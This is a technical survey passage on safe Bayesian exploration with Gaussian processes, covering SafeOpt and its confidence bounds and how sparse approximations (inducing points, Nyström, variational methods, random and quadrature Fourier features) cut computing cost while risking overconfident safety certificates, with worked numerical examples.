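# Sparse and approximate Gaussian processes in safe exploration

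## Safe exploration with Gaussian processes and its computing cost

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system by trying actions on it when some actions would do unacceptable harm. A doctor faces this problem when searching for the best electrical stimulation pattern for a patient with a spinal cord injury, as does an engineer tuning a flying robot's controller on the robot itself. The usual tool is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions that gives a best guess and a standard deviation at every input. A safe exploration algorithm tries an action only if the best guess of its safety value, minus several standard deviations, is above a threshold. Exact GP computation becomes slow as data accumulate, so large applications use faster approximations, and the safety margin then depends on an approximate standard deviation.

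### The learner's problem

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) formulates the problem in the way most later work follows. A learner picks inputs from a finite set D and after each pick sees a noisy value y = f(x) + ε of an unknown function f. The goal is to find the input with the highest f while trying only inputs that satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a fixed safety threshold. The learner starts from a seed set of safe inputs, because without one it would have no input it was allowed to try first. In many applications, the quantity to maximise differs from the quantity that must stay above the threshold, so *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) models a separate safety function s and requires s(x) ≥ 0. The reasoning about safety is the same in both cases, and below f is the function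 that determines whether an input is safe.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports an experiment on a quadrotor. The input was a pair of controller gains, and the output was a score for how well the vehicle carried out a one-metre change of position. There were 10,000 candidate pairs, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses a GP to search for a maximum but has no safety rule, would have started with the gains (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain, and these make the controller unstable. The safe algorithm started with a sluggish but stable controller at (−0.4, −0.4) and worked outwards, and none of its 30 experiments fell below the threshold.

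Because the learner works outwards from the seed set, it cannot cross a stretch of unsafe inputs to reach another safe region, even though the global maximum may lie there. Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the best input that a learner could reach from the seed set through a chain of safe steps, when it knows f only up to an error ε.

### The model

A kernel k(x, x') gives the strength of the relation between the function's values at two inputs. The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x')²/2ℓ²), is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards 0 once they lie a few lengthscales ℓ apart. Suppose the learner has observed values y = (y₁, …, yₙ) at inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Write K for the n × n matrix of kernel values between those inputs, kₙ(x) for the vector of kernel values between them and a new input x, and λ for the noise variance that the model assumes. With a prior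 mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at x are

μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is its prior value k(x, x) minus the part explained by the data. It depends only on where the learner has measured, not on the observed values y.

Every kernel also defines a function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains all weighted sums of kernel bumps, f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), so a single bump of height 2 has norm 2 when k(x, x) = 1. The RKHS norm bound B is an assumed upper limit on the norm of f. It restricts how fast f can change, because |f(x) − f(x')| is at most B √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x') + k(x', x')). With B = 2 and a squared-exponential kernel with k(x, x) = 1, values half a lengthscale apart can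 differ by at most 0.97.

Here f is a fixed, unknown function. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, stress that the GP prior and the Gaussian noise model only help to design the algorithm, and that the guarantee holds even if f is not a random draw from the prior. The randomness in the guarantee comes only from the noise and any random choices the learner makes.

### The exact confidence bound

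A textbook interval of two standard deviations covers one input at one time, for data that someone collected without looking at the results. Safe exploration needs much more: an interval that holds at all inputs and in all rounds at once, although the learner chose each input after seeing the noise in the earlier measurements. The bound that achieves this has the form

|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(x) for all x and all n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

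where the confidence width is

βₙ = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/λ)).

This form comes from an inequality in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, proved the inequality more simply and remarked that the kernel bandit literature had largely overlooked it. Most analyses of safe exploration use a slightly looser version by Chowdhury and Gopalan, B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))). This version fixes λ at 1 + 2/T for a run of T rounds and replaces the determinant by its worst case γ (defined below).

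The term B in β limits the bias that arises because regularisation pulls the posterior mean towards zero, and the other term covers the noise. In the simplest case, λ = R = 1, Chowdhury and Gopalan derive the noise term as follows. For any function g fixed in advance, exp(Σ εᵢ g(xᵢ) − ½ Σ g(xᵢ)²) has an expected value of at most 1, however the learner picks its inputs. Averaging over functions g drawn from the GP keeps the expectation at or below 1 and turns the expression into exp(½N²)/√det(I + K), where N is the size of the accumulated noise, measured on a scale that grows with the data. The probability that a non-negative process of this kind ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the noise term. Statisticians call such an inequality self-normalised because the data set the scale on which it measures the noise. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a variant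 from a running upper bound on the accumulated variance, and this bound need not be fixed in advance.

The guarantee is conditional, and it is worth going through the conditions one at a time.

- **Function class.** The function f lies in the RKHS of the very kernel that the model uses, and the learner knows a number B at least as large as its norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the right family of kernels is not enough, since a function can belong to the space for one lengthscale and fall outside the space for another.
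- **Noise.** Given the past, the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known constant R, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Bounded noise qualifies.
- **Predictable inputs.** Each input depends only on earlier data, and possibly on the learner's own random choices. It cannot depend on the noise in the measurement about to come.
- **Exact posterior.** The μ and σ in the inequality are those of the formulas above, computed from all n observations with a fixed kernel and a fixed λ.

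Approximation violates the last condition, so the proof does not apply to an approximate σ, even one that looks close to the exact σ on a plot.

### How much the data can tell

Half the logarithm of the determinant in β, ½ ln det(I + K/λ), is the information that n observations give about f. The maximum information gain γₙ is the largest value of this quantity over all choices of n inputs. With λ = 0.1 and k(x, x) = 1, one observation gives 1.2 units of information. A hundred observations at inputs too far apart to be related give 120, whereas a hundred at a single input give only 3.5.

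A closely related quantity, the effective dimension, counts directions instead of information. It is the sum of the observed inputs' ridge leverage scores, where each score is the input's posterior variance divided by λ, and it equals the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹. In the same example, the effective dimension is 91 for a hundred unrelated inputs and just under 1 for a hundred repeats of one input. *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching* (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2019) shows that the log determinant and the effective dimension agree up to a logarithmic factor. Both grow slowly for smooth kernels. Under the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ grows no faster than (ln n)^(d+1), so most observations in a long run are largely redundant, and every approximation method exploits this redundancy.

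Regret bounds also depend on information gain. Regret is the total reward that a learner loses by not choosing the best input in every round. The standard low-regret algorithm, GP-UCB, always picks the input with the highest upper confidence bound μ + βσ. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved that the regret of their version grows at most like √T(B√γ + γ). Whitehouse and colleagues tightened the analysis by letting λ depend on the kernel's smoothness, and proved that regret grows more slowly than T for the rougher Matérn kernels as well. GP-UCB has no safety rule, so it can choose inputs with bad outcomes now to get better ones later.

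### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, uses the same confidence bounds but restricts where the learner may go. In the variant by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which is popular in robotics, a round runs like this:

1. For every candidate x, compute the lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and the upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x).
2. Form the certified safe set S of all candidates with l(x) ≥ h.
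3. Within S, mark the potential maximisers, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
4. Within S, mark the expanders. To test a candidate, pretend that a noise-free measurement there returned u(x), recompute the posterior, and check whether any input outside S would now enter it.
5. Among maximisers and expanders, try the input with the widest interval u(x) − l(x).
6. Add the measured value to the data and start again.

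The original algorithm differs in the second and fourth steps. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on the slope of f, and certifies x' if some input x in the current safe set has l(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h, where d is the distance between them. It also intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so the bounds only tighten and the safe set never shrinks. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L because in practice it was one more number to tune. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses the same sets of safe points, maximisers and expanders to tune a communication network while keeping its safety measures from falling below their thresholds.

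The safety proof follows directly from the confidence bound. If the bound holds, the true value at any certified input is at least l(x), which is at least h. So with probability 1 − δ, every certificate the algorithm issues in a run is correct, and Bottero and colleagues state the result in this joint form. For the original algorithm, Sui and colleagues prove that the learner comes within ε of the best reachable value after a number of rounds that grows with β²γ/ε² and with the size of the reachable set. Tight bounds also matter for progress, because an overly large β stops the safe set from growing.

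### A worked example

Let the kernel be squared-exponential with lengthscale 1 and variance 1, the noise variance λ = 0.1, the threshold 0 and β = 2. The learner has one observation, y = 2 at x = 0. The formulas reduce to

μ(x) = (2/1.1) e^(−x²/2) and σ²(x) = 1 − e^(−x²)/1.1.

| x | mean | standard deviation | lower bound | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 1.22 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | yes |
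| 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.01 | yes |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.82 | −0.53 | no |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | −1.74 | no |

Setting μ(x) = 2σ(x) and solving gives e^(−x²) = 0.576, so the certified safe set is about |x| ≤ 0.74. At x = 1 the mean is still well above the threshold, and only the large standard deviation prevents the input from being certified. Far from the data, the standard deviation returns to 1, its value before any measurement, and the lower bound falls to −2.

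The intervals are widest at the two edges of the certified set, and both edges are expanders, so SafeOpt measures at one of them next. If a measurement at x = 0.74 returns 1.4, the right-hand edge of the set moves to about 1.17.

The example here uses β = 2 for convenience, though real implementations often use the same value. For B = 2, δ = 0.05 and Gaussian noise of the assumed variance, the self-normalised formula gives β = 2 + √(2 ln 20 + ln 11) ≈ 4.9, which shrinks the certified set after the first observation to |x| ≤ 0.21. The original SafeOpt analysis uses an older formula from Srinivas and colleagues, which has a factor of 300 under the square root and would put β above 100. With confidence intervals that wide, even the observed input would fail the safety test and would count as safe only because it belongs to the seed set.

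### Where the cost arises

The posterior mean and variance can be computed by hand after one observation, but with n observations they require solving linear systems with the n × n matrix K + λI. A program first factorises this matrix into triangular matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Computing the mean then takes about n operations per candidate, because the same vector of weights serves for all of them. Each candidate also has its own vector kₙ(x), so its variance needs a separate triangular solve of about n² operations. Calandriello and colleagues give a total on the order of A·T³ operations for A candidates and T rounds.

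For the quadrotor, with 10,000 candidates and 30 observations, computing the variances takes some nine million operations in the last round, which a laptop does in an instant. With 10,000 observations, it takes 10¹² operations in the last round and about 3 × 10¹⁵ over the whole run. Memory is also a limit, since at n = 100,000 the matrix alone fills 80 gigabytes in standard double precision.

Careful programming reduces this computation. A new observation adds one row to the factorisation, which takes on the order of n² operations rather than n³. If the candidates form a fixed list, a program can also store intermediate results for each one and update its variance in about n operations, but this requires keeping A·n numbers in memory. These savings are lost whenever the kernel's parameters change or the candidates are not a fixed list.

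SafeOpt requires more computation than GP-UCB because its expander test needs a new posterior for each safe candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a direct implementation recomputes the matrix inverse every time. They instead went through the safe candidates in order of decreasing uncertainty and stopped at the first expander, since the algorithm tries only the most uncertain input anyway. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of parameters. A grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 points for two parameters and 100 million for four.

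### What a wrong bound costs

GP-UCB and SafeOpt use the same posterior, which takes about as much computation in each, so an approximation that speeds up one should speed up the other. But an approximation error has very different consequences in the two algorithms. If an approximate model overrates a poor input, GP-UCB tries it, observes a low value, and after a few repetitions the new data lower the estimate. Calandriello and colleagues rely on this kind of correction to show that low regret does not require an approximation that is accurate everywhere. Regret is a sum over rounds, so 100 bad rounds out of 10,000, each adding one unit of regret, raise the average regret per round by only 0.01.

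A low-regret algorithm can recover from a wrong confidence bound as long as its errors lead it to collect data that reveal them. But if the model's mean and standard deviation at the best input are both too low, GP-UCB may never return to that input, and its cumulative regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

A safety certificate requires f(x) ≥ h in every round, so collecting that data from 100 bad rounds means violating the constraint 100 times, and the first violation may destroy the robot or injure the patient. Fiedler and colleagues distinguish this setting from robot learning in which a crash only spoils one run and a few crashes are acceptable for the sake of faster progress. They add that a hard constraint permits no tuning phase, so the learner cannot find out by trial that its intervals are too narrow.

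## How inducing points, the Nyström method and Fourier features cut the cost

Inducing points, the Nyström method and Fourier features all avoid the n × n matrix K + λI by replacing the kernel k(x, x') with an approximation q(x, x') = φ(x)ᵀφ(x'). Here φ(x) is a list of m numbers, called the features of x, and m is much smaller than n. The unknown function becomes a weighted sum of these features, so the model has only m weights to estimate, however many observations arrive.

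Write Φ for the n × m matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the observed inputs. Putting q in place of k in the exact formulas and rearranging gives

μ̃(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ Φᵀy

σ̃²(x) = λ φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ(x)

The rearrangement uses the identity Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ, which replaces an n × n inverse with an m × m one. Forming ΦᵀΦ takes n·m² operations and factorising it takes about m³. With n = 10,000 and m = 200, the total is around 4 × 10⁸ operations instead of 10¹². Computing each candidate's variance then takes m² = 40,000 operations instead of n² = 10⁸. As long as the features stay fixed, a new observation only adds φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ to ΦᵀΦ.

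Both formulas are exact for the kernel q, but the confidence bound that a safe learner relies on holds for the kernel k. The methods differ in how they choose the features and how they handle the difference between q and k.

### Inducing points as a projection

The inducing-point approach picks m inputs z₁, …, zₘ and restricts the model to weighted sums of the kernel bumps centred on them, f = Σ βⱼ k(·, zⱼ). Write W for the m × m matrix of kernel values between inducing points, C for the n × m matrix of kernel values between observed inputs and inducing points, and c(x) for the vector of kernel values between the inducing points and a new input x. Wild, Kanagawa and Sejdinovic (2021), in *Connections and Equivalences between the Nyström Method and Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, obtain the approximate mean by regularised least squares inside this restricted family. The weights β minimise

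‖y − Cβ‖² + λ βᵀWβ,

where the second term is λ times the squared RKHS norm of f. Setting the derivative to zero gives (CᵀC + λW)β = Cᵀy, and therefore

μ̃(x) = c(x)ᵀ (CᵀC + λW)⁻¹ Cᵀy.

This is the general formula above with the features φ(x) = W^(−1/2) c(x), whose inner product is the approximate kernel q(x, x') = c(x)ᵀW⁻¹c(x'). On the observed inputs, this kernel replaces K with CW⁻¹Cᵀ, a matrix of rank m. When the inducing points are a subset of the data, C consists of m columns of K, and CW⁻¹Cᵀ is the Nyström approximation of K.

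Geometrically, the same construction is an orthogonal projection. The m bumps span an m-dimensional subspace of the RKHS, and the projection of a function f in the RKHS is the closest point to f in that subspace. It is also the smoothest function (the one with the smallest norm) that agrees with f at all the inducing points. The inner product of the projections of the bumps k(·, x) and k(·, x') is q(x, x'). Wild and colleagues show that functions in the subspace have the same norm under q as under k. Projection never increases a function's norm, so if f has norm at most B, its projection does too.

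The residual variance r(x) = k(x, x) − q(x, x) is the squared distance between the bump at x and its projection. It is zero at an inducing point and rises towards k(x, x) far from all of them. The projection of f differs from f at x by at most B√r(x), and some function of norm B attains this bound.

For a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and a single inducing point at 0, r(x) = 1 − e^(−x²). This is 0 at the inducing point, 0.63 at x = 1 and 0.9999 at x = 3. With B = 2, the projection can miss the true value at x = 1 by 1.59 even when f(0) is known exactly. More data cannot remove this error, because it comes from the choice of inducing points.

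### Four predictive variances

Four methods start from the same inducing points but treat the residual variance differently. Subset of regressors uses q as the prior kernel everywhere. The deterministic training conditional (DTC) uses q to learn from the data but restores the prior variance k(x, x) at the new input. The fully independent training conditional (FITC) also treats the residual variance at each observed input as extra independent noise in that observation. Michalis Titsias's variational method keeps the original prior and searches for the best approximation to the exact posterior that m inducing points can express.

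Let v(x; Λ) = c(x)ᵀ (W + CᵀΛ⁻¹C)⁻¹ c(x), where Λ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances, one per observation. The four predictive variances are then

| Method | Predictive variance at x | Noise variances in Λ | Residual variance at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of regressors | v(x; Λ) | λ | dropped |
| DTC | r(x) + v(x; Λ) | λ | kept |
| FITC | r(x) + v(x; Λ) | λ + r(xᵢ) | kept |
| Variational (Titsias) | r(x) + v(x; Λ) | λ | kept |

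The first, second and fourth methods share the mean derived above. FITC's mean is c(x)ᵀ(W + CᵀΛ⁻¹C)⁻¹CᵀΛ⁻¹y, which gives less weight to observations far from the inducing points.

A small example makes the difference visible. Keep the single inducing point at 0, set λ = 0.1, and suppose the learner has one observation at x = 0 and one at x = 1. The standard deviations are

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 3 |
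|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Subset of regressors | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| DTC and variational | 0.26 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| FITC | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The subset of regressors approximation gives a standard deviation of almost zero at x = 3, two lengthscales from the nearest observation. The mean and the standard deviation both shrink in proportion to e^(−x²/2), so their ratio is the same everywhere. If the two measurements are 2 and 1.4, the mean is 7.4 standard deviations above zero at every input. With a safety threshold of 0 and β = 4.9, the learner would certify the whole real line as safe after two observations.

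The other three methods avoid this by adding r(x), but at x = 1 they overestimate the uncertainty because their only inducing point cannot represent what the learner measured there. At x = 0, DTC and the variational method are slightly overconfident. They treat f(1) as exactly e^(−1/2) times f(0), so they overstate how much the measurement at x = 1 reveals about f(0). FITC treats the deviation from this relation as noise and recovers the exact value, but only because a single observation lies off the inducing point. With several, FITC ignores the correlations between their deviations.

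*Sparse Spectrum Gaussian Process for Bayesian Optimization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes FITC as known for underestimating variance and the variational method as known for overestimating it. The example shows that these descriptions do not hold at every input, which matters because a safety certificate concerns one input at a time.

### Why Nyström regression and the variational method give the same mean

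The variational method looks quite different from least squares in a subspace. It considers all GPs in which the function values at the inducing points have some Gaussian distribution with mean vector a and covariance S, and in which every other value follows from these as it would under the prior. Among them it picks the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to the exact posterior. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they agree. It involves the unknown exact posterior, so the algorithm maximises a computable substitute,

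L = log p(y) − KL,

where p(y) is the probability density that the exact model assigns to the data. L is a lower bound on log p(y), and because log p(y) does not depend on a or S, raising L by some amount lowers the KL divergence by exactly that amount.

Wild and colleagues explain why this leads back to Nyström regression. They split −2λL into a part that depends on the mean vector a, a part that depends on the covariance S, and the sum of the residual variances at the observed inputs. The first part is the least-squares objective above, with f as the function in the subspace that takes the values a at the inducing points. The best variational mean and the Nyström estimate therefore solve the same problem if the regression's penalty matches the noise variance.

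The equivalence lets researchers transfer results between two literatures that developed separately. For example, results from kernel regression on how well random subsets of the data span the RKHS also apply to sparse GPs. But the equivalence covers only the mean. If "Nyström" is taken to mean using q as the prior kernel, the result is the subset-of-regressors variance, which omits r(x) and would lead to very different safety margins around the same predictions.

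Wild and colleagues also interpret the variational variance without assuming that f is random. Away from the observed inputs, the variance plus λ is the sum of two squared worst-case errors. One is the largest error of noise-free interpolation from the inducing points, over functions of norm 1 in the original space. The other is the largest error of Nyström regression from the data, over functions of norm 1 in the smaller space of q with a noise term added. This interpretation suits safe exploration better than the Bayesian one because safe exploration assumes a fixed f with bounded norm.

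With the best a and S filled in, the lower bound becomes

L = log N(y; 0, CW⁻¹Cᵀ + λI) − t/(2λ), with t = r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ),

where N(y; 0, A) is the Gaussian density of y with mean zero and covariance A. DTC has the same predictions but lacks the last term when it tunes the kernel's parameters or the inducing points. The term penalises placements that leave observed inputs poorly represented. Tuning with it has a cost as well: Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2019), in *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, note that maximising L over the parameters tends to overestimate the noise variance, although the bias practically disappears with enough inducing points.

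Software for very large datasets often adjusts a and S by gradient steps on small batches of data instead of using the closed-form solution. This reduces the computation per step from n·m² to m² times the batch size. The guarantees for the closed-form solution apply to the resulting model only once the optimiser has converged. Stopping earlier adds optimisation error to the approximation error.

### How many inducing points the data require

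Computation time of order n·m² is linear in n only if m stays fixed, and Burt and colleagues show that m must grow with n to keep the approximation accurate. If the observations come from the model's own prior, the expected KL divergence between the approximate and the exact posterior lies between t/(2λ) and t/λ. Every new observation adds its residual variance to t, so with a fixed set of inducing points the divergence grows roughly in proportion to n. In their example, which has 15 inducing points and inputs spread evenly over the interval [0, 5], the approximation gets worse as data accumulate, although the interval stays the same, because the new data sharpen the exact posterior and 15 points can no longer express the detail.

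The number of inducing points m can grow much more slowly than n. For the squared-exponential kernel and normally distributed inputs in d dimensions, Burt and colleagues prove that m on the order of (ln n)^d is enough to make the KL divergence vanish. The rougher Matérn kernels need more. In *Improved Convergence Rates for Sparse Approximation Methods in Kernel-Based Learning*, Vakili, Scarlett and colleagues (2022) require only that the approximate mean converge to f at every input, which is a weaker condition than a vanishing divergence. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν, they need m to grow like n^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithms, compared with the n^(2d/(2ν−d)) they take from the KL analysis. With ν = 5/2, these exponents are 1/6 and 1/2 in one input dimension, and 3/8 and 3 in three dimensions. The KL requirement is therefore useless in three dimensions, since it calls for n³ inducing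 points for n observations.

These rates depend on how the inputs are chosen. Burt and colleagues assume that inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, and Vakili and colleagues assume that a learner repeatedly measures where it is most uncertain. SafeOpt meets neither assumption, because it measures only inside a certified set that changes as it learns. The rates therefore give only a starting estimate of how many points a particular run needs.

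The usual advice is to add inducing points until L stops rising. Burt and colleagues point out that this is necessary but not sufficient, because L can level off below log p(y). Titsias also derived an upper bound on log p(y) that takes n·m² operations to compute. The difference between this bound and L is at least as large as the KL divergence, so a small difference on the actual data shows that the approximation is good, and the exact posterior doesn't have to be computed.

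Inducing variables can also be weighted averages of f over the whole input space, rather than its values at single points. The most efficient weights that can be chosen without using the observed values come from the kernel's eigenfunctions. These are the independent shapes that make up the kernel's functions, ordered by how much variance each contributes. With m such variables, the expected value of t is n times the sum of all the eigenvalues after the m-th. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 in one dimension, the divergence therefore tends to zero as n increases if m grows faster than n^(1/5). However, the eigenfunctions depend on the distribution of the inputs, and convenient formulas exist only for special cases such as the squared-exponential kernel with Gaussian inputs.

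### Where to put them

Titsias proposed treating the inducing points as parameters and maximising L over their positions. This optimisation is hard, with many local optima, and a learner would have to repeat it whenever new data arrive. In *Inducing Point Allocation for Sparse Gaussian Processes in High-Throughput Bayesian Optimisation*, Moss, Ober and Picheny (2023) therefore choose the points by a direct rule at the start of each round and keep them fixed while fitting the model.

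The simplest rules for choosing inducing points take a random subset of the data or the centres of a k-means clustering of the observed inputs. K-means puts points where the data are but doesn't use the kernel, so it spreads them the same way whether f varies quickly or slowly. Vakili and colleagues note that k-means selection has no theoretical guarantees.

Greedy variance selection uses the kernel to choose points. Starting from an empty set, it repeatedly adds the observed input with the largest residual variance r given the points already chosen. Selecting m points takes n·m² operations, no more than the fit takes. Because each step removes the largest remaining residual, it reduces the sum t that controls the KL divergence.

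The greedy rule approximates a determinantal point process, which draws a set of m points with probability proportional to the determinant of their kernel matrix W. For two points with k(x, x) = 1, the determinant is 1 − k(z₁, z₂)². Under the squared-exponential kernel, this is 0.22 for points half a lengthscale apart and 0.98 for points two lengthscales apart, so the process draws the second pair more than four times as often. Burt and colleagues proved that points drawn this way give a small expected KL divergence. Exact sampling takes enough computation to cancel much of the computation saved, and finding the single most probable set is NP-hard, so in practice people use approximate sampling or the greedy rule.

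Ridge leverage score sampling picks each observation with a probability that increases with its score, which favours observations that no others can replace. This method has strong guarantees, but computing exact scores requires the exact posterior that the approximation was meant to avoid. Musco and Musco solved this by estimating the scores recursively from smaller samples, and Calandriello and colleagues showed that scores from a bandit algorithm's approximate posterior also suffice.

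All these rules are designed to make the model accurate wherever there are data. Moss and colleagues argue that this wastes inducing points when only part of the space matters. They give each point z a quality weight w(z), multiply the probability of each set of points by the squares of its weights, and prove that the greedy rule then picks the input with the largest w(z)√r(z). When the goal is to maximize f, they set w(z) to the expected amount by which f(z) exceeds the lowest predicted value, estimated with the previous round's model.

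Moss and colleagues tested this on five standard test functions in four to six dimensions, with 5,000 noisy evaluations in batches of 100 and either 250 or 500 inducing points. On Shekel and Michalewicz, only the weighted rule found the optimum precisely. On Hartmann, all rules did about equally well with 500 points, and on Rosenbrock the choice of rule made no difference. The exact GP became too slow after about 1,000 evaluations. By then it had settled in a local optimum on some of the harder functions, while the sparse models went on to converge. Moss and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the sparse models' limited capacity to represent misleading regions.

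Another of their experiments, closer to safe exploration, was to learn where in Nigeria the rate of a malaria parasite exceeds a critical level. As with a safety threshold, the boundary matters most, so they gave the largest weights to inputs where the model's latent function was near zero. With 50 inducing points, accuracy on held-out locations was 89 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the unweighted greedy rule. They used the same boundary weight for the three constraints of a heat exchanger design problem, where 100 inducing points gave trade-offs comparable to those of an exact GP.

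A safe learner could place its inducing points along the edge of the certified set in this way, because small changes in the standard deviation there determine which inputs it may try. But the weights come from the previous approximate model, so if that model misplaces the boundary, the next one will concentrate its detail in the wrong place. An accuracy of 89 per cent still puts about one location in nine on the wrong side. The experiment shows that placement can sharpen an estimate of the boundary, but it did not test whether the intervals around that estimate were wide enough.

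### Random Fourier features

Fourier features require no choice of inducing points, and they do not depend on the data at all. They apply to kernels that depend only on the difference x − x', such as the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels. Bochner's theorem states that every continuous kernel of this kind is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. If k(x, x) = 1, this measure is a probability distribution p over frequencies ω, and

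k(x, x') = E[cos(ωᵀ(x − x'))], with ω drawn from p.

For the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ, the spectral density p is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/ℓ² in each dimension, so a shorter lengthscale gives more weight to high frequencies.

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) approximates the kernel, which is an expectation over frequencies distributed as p, by an average over random draws. The method draws m frequencies ωᵢ from p and m phases bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2π, and the i-th feature is √(2/m) cos(ωᵢᵀx + bᵢ). The average of 2 cos(ωᵀx + b) cos(ωᵀx' + b) over the phase b is cos(ωᵀ(x − x')), so the expected value of φ(x)ᵀφ(x') is k(x, x'). The formulas for μ̃ and σ̃² at the start of the section apply unchanged.

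For a single pair of inputs, the error is typically of order 1/√m. Safe exploration needs a statement about all pairs at once, and Rahimi and Recht proved one. In the form that Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, give, with a constant that later work reduced from 256 to 66, the probability that the error exceeds ε somewhere is at most

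66 (s·w/ε)² exp(−mε²/(8(d + 2))),

where w is the diameter of the input region and s is the root-mean-square length of the frequencies. For a two-dimensional region of diameter 10, a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, an error of at most 0.1 requires about 55,000 features. An error of at most 0.01 requires about seven million. The bound is pessimistic, but no sharper constant changes the 1/ε² in it, which means that each extra digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many features.

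The Nyström kernel comes from a projection, so q(x, x) never exceeds k(x, x), and the residual r(x) is the variance missing at each input. By contrast, many implementations of Fourier features use a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and since sin² + cos² = 1, they reproduce the prior variance k(x, x) exactly. The residual is then zero everywhere, although the model has only a finite number of weights. Once the data have determined those weights, σ̃ is small at every input, even far from any observation, with no residual to add back.

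### Tuned frequencies and quadrature

Choosing better frequencies can reduce the number of features needed. A sparse-spectrum GP starts with sine and cosine pairs at random frequencies, then adjusts the frequencies and the kernel's other parameters to maximise the probability density the model assigns to the observed data. Yang and colleagues give the amount of computation as n·m² for m frequencies, and the optimiser repeats this computation at every step.

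The uniform bound for random features no longer applies once the frequencies are tuned, because it assumes they are drawn from p independently of the data. The inner products of the tuned features may approximate a different kernel that happens to fit the measurements, so a norm bound B for f in the space of k no longer describes the model in use. Yang and colleagues found the resulting posterior overconfident and changed the tuning objective to favour more uncertainty about where the maximum lies. Their change is designed for optimisation and deliberately leaves the model overconfident in regions that look unpromising. This makes it unsuitable for safe exploration, because the constraint may fail in those regions.

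Quadrature features keep the original kernel and improve the averaging. Mutný and Krause (2018), in *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features*, replace the random draws with Gauss-Hermite quadrature, a classical rule that evaluates an integral against a Gaussian density at carefully chosen points with carefully chosen weights. Because the cosine is a very smooth function, a few points give high accuracy. For the squared-exponential kernel on the unit cube [0, 1]^d with j frequencies per dimension, *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019) quotes their error bound as

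ε ≤ d·2^(d−1) · (1/√2) · (e/(4ℓ²j))^j.

In one dimension with ℓ = 0.5, five frequencies guarantee an error below 0.034 and ten guarantee one below 0.000002. The error starts to fall this quickly only when j exceeds about 1/ℓ², so functions that vary over short distances need many more frequencies.

The quadrature rule places its frequencies on a grid, so j frequencies per dimension make j^d in d dimensions. Ten per dimension makes 100 in two dimensions and a million in six. For a fixed d, the number of features needed for accuracy ε grows like (ln(1/ε))^d, compared with 1/ε² for random features, so quadrature is far better in low dimensions but unusable in high ones. Mutný and Krause get around this by assuming that f is a sum of functions that each depend on a small group of variables. If twenty variables split into ten separate pairs, the method needs ten grids of 100 frequencies each instead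 of a single grid of 10²⁰. A safety certificate based on this assumption may not hold if the true safety function doesn't split up this way.

### From kernel error to posterior error

A kernel error of 0.005 is harmless when there are few data. For example, suppose the kernel is squared-exponential with lengthscale 1, λ = 0.1, and the learner has measured f once at −0.1 and once at 0.1. The correct kernel value between these inputs is 0.980. If the approximation returns 0.985 and is exact everywhere else, the approximate model gives a standard deviation of 0.764 at x = 1, compared with the correct value of 0.765.

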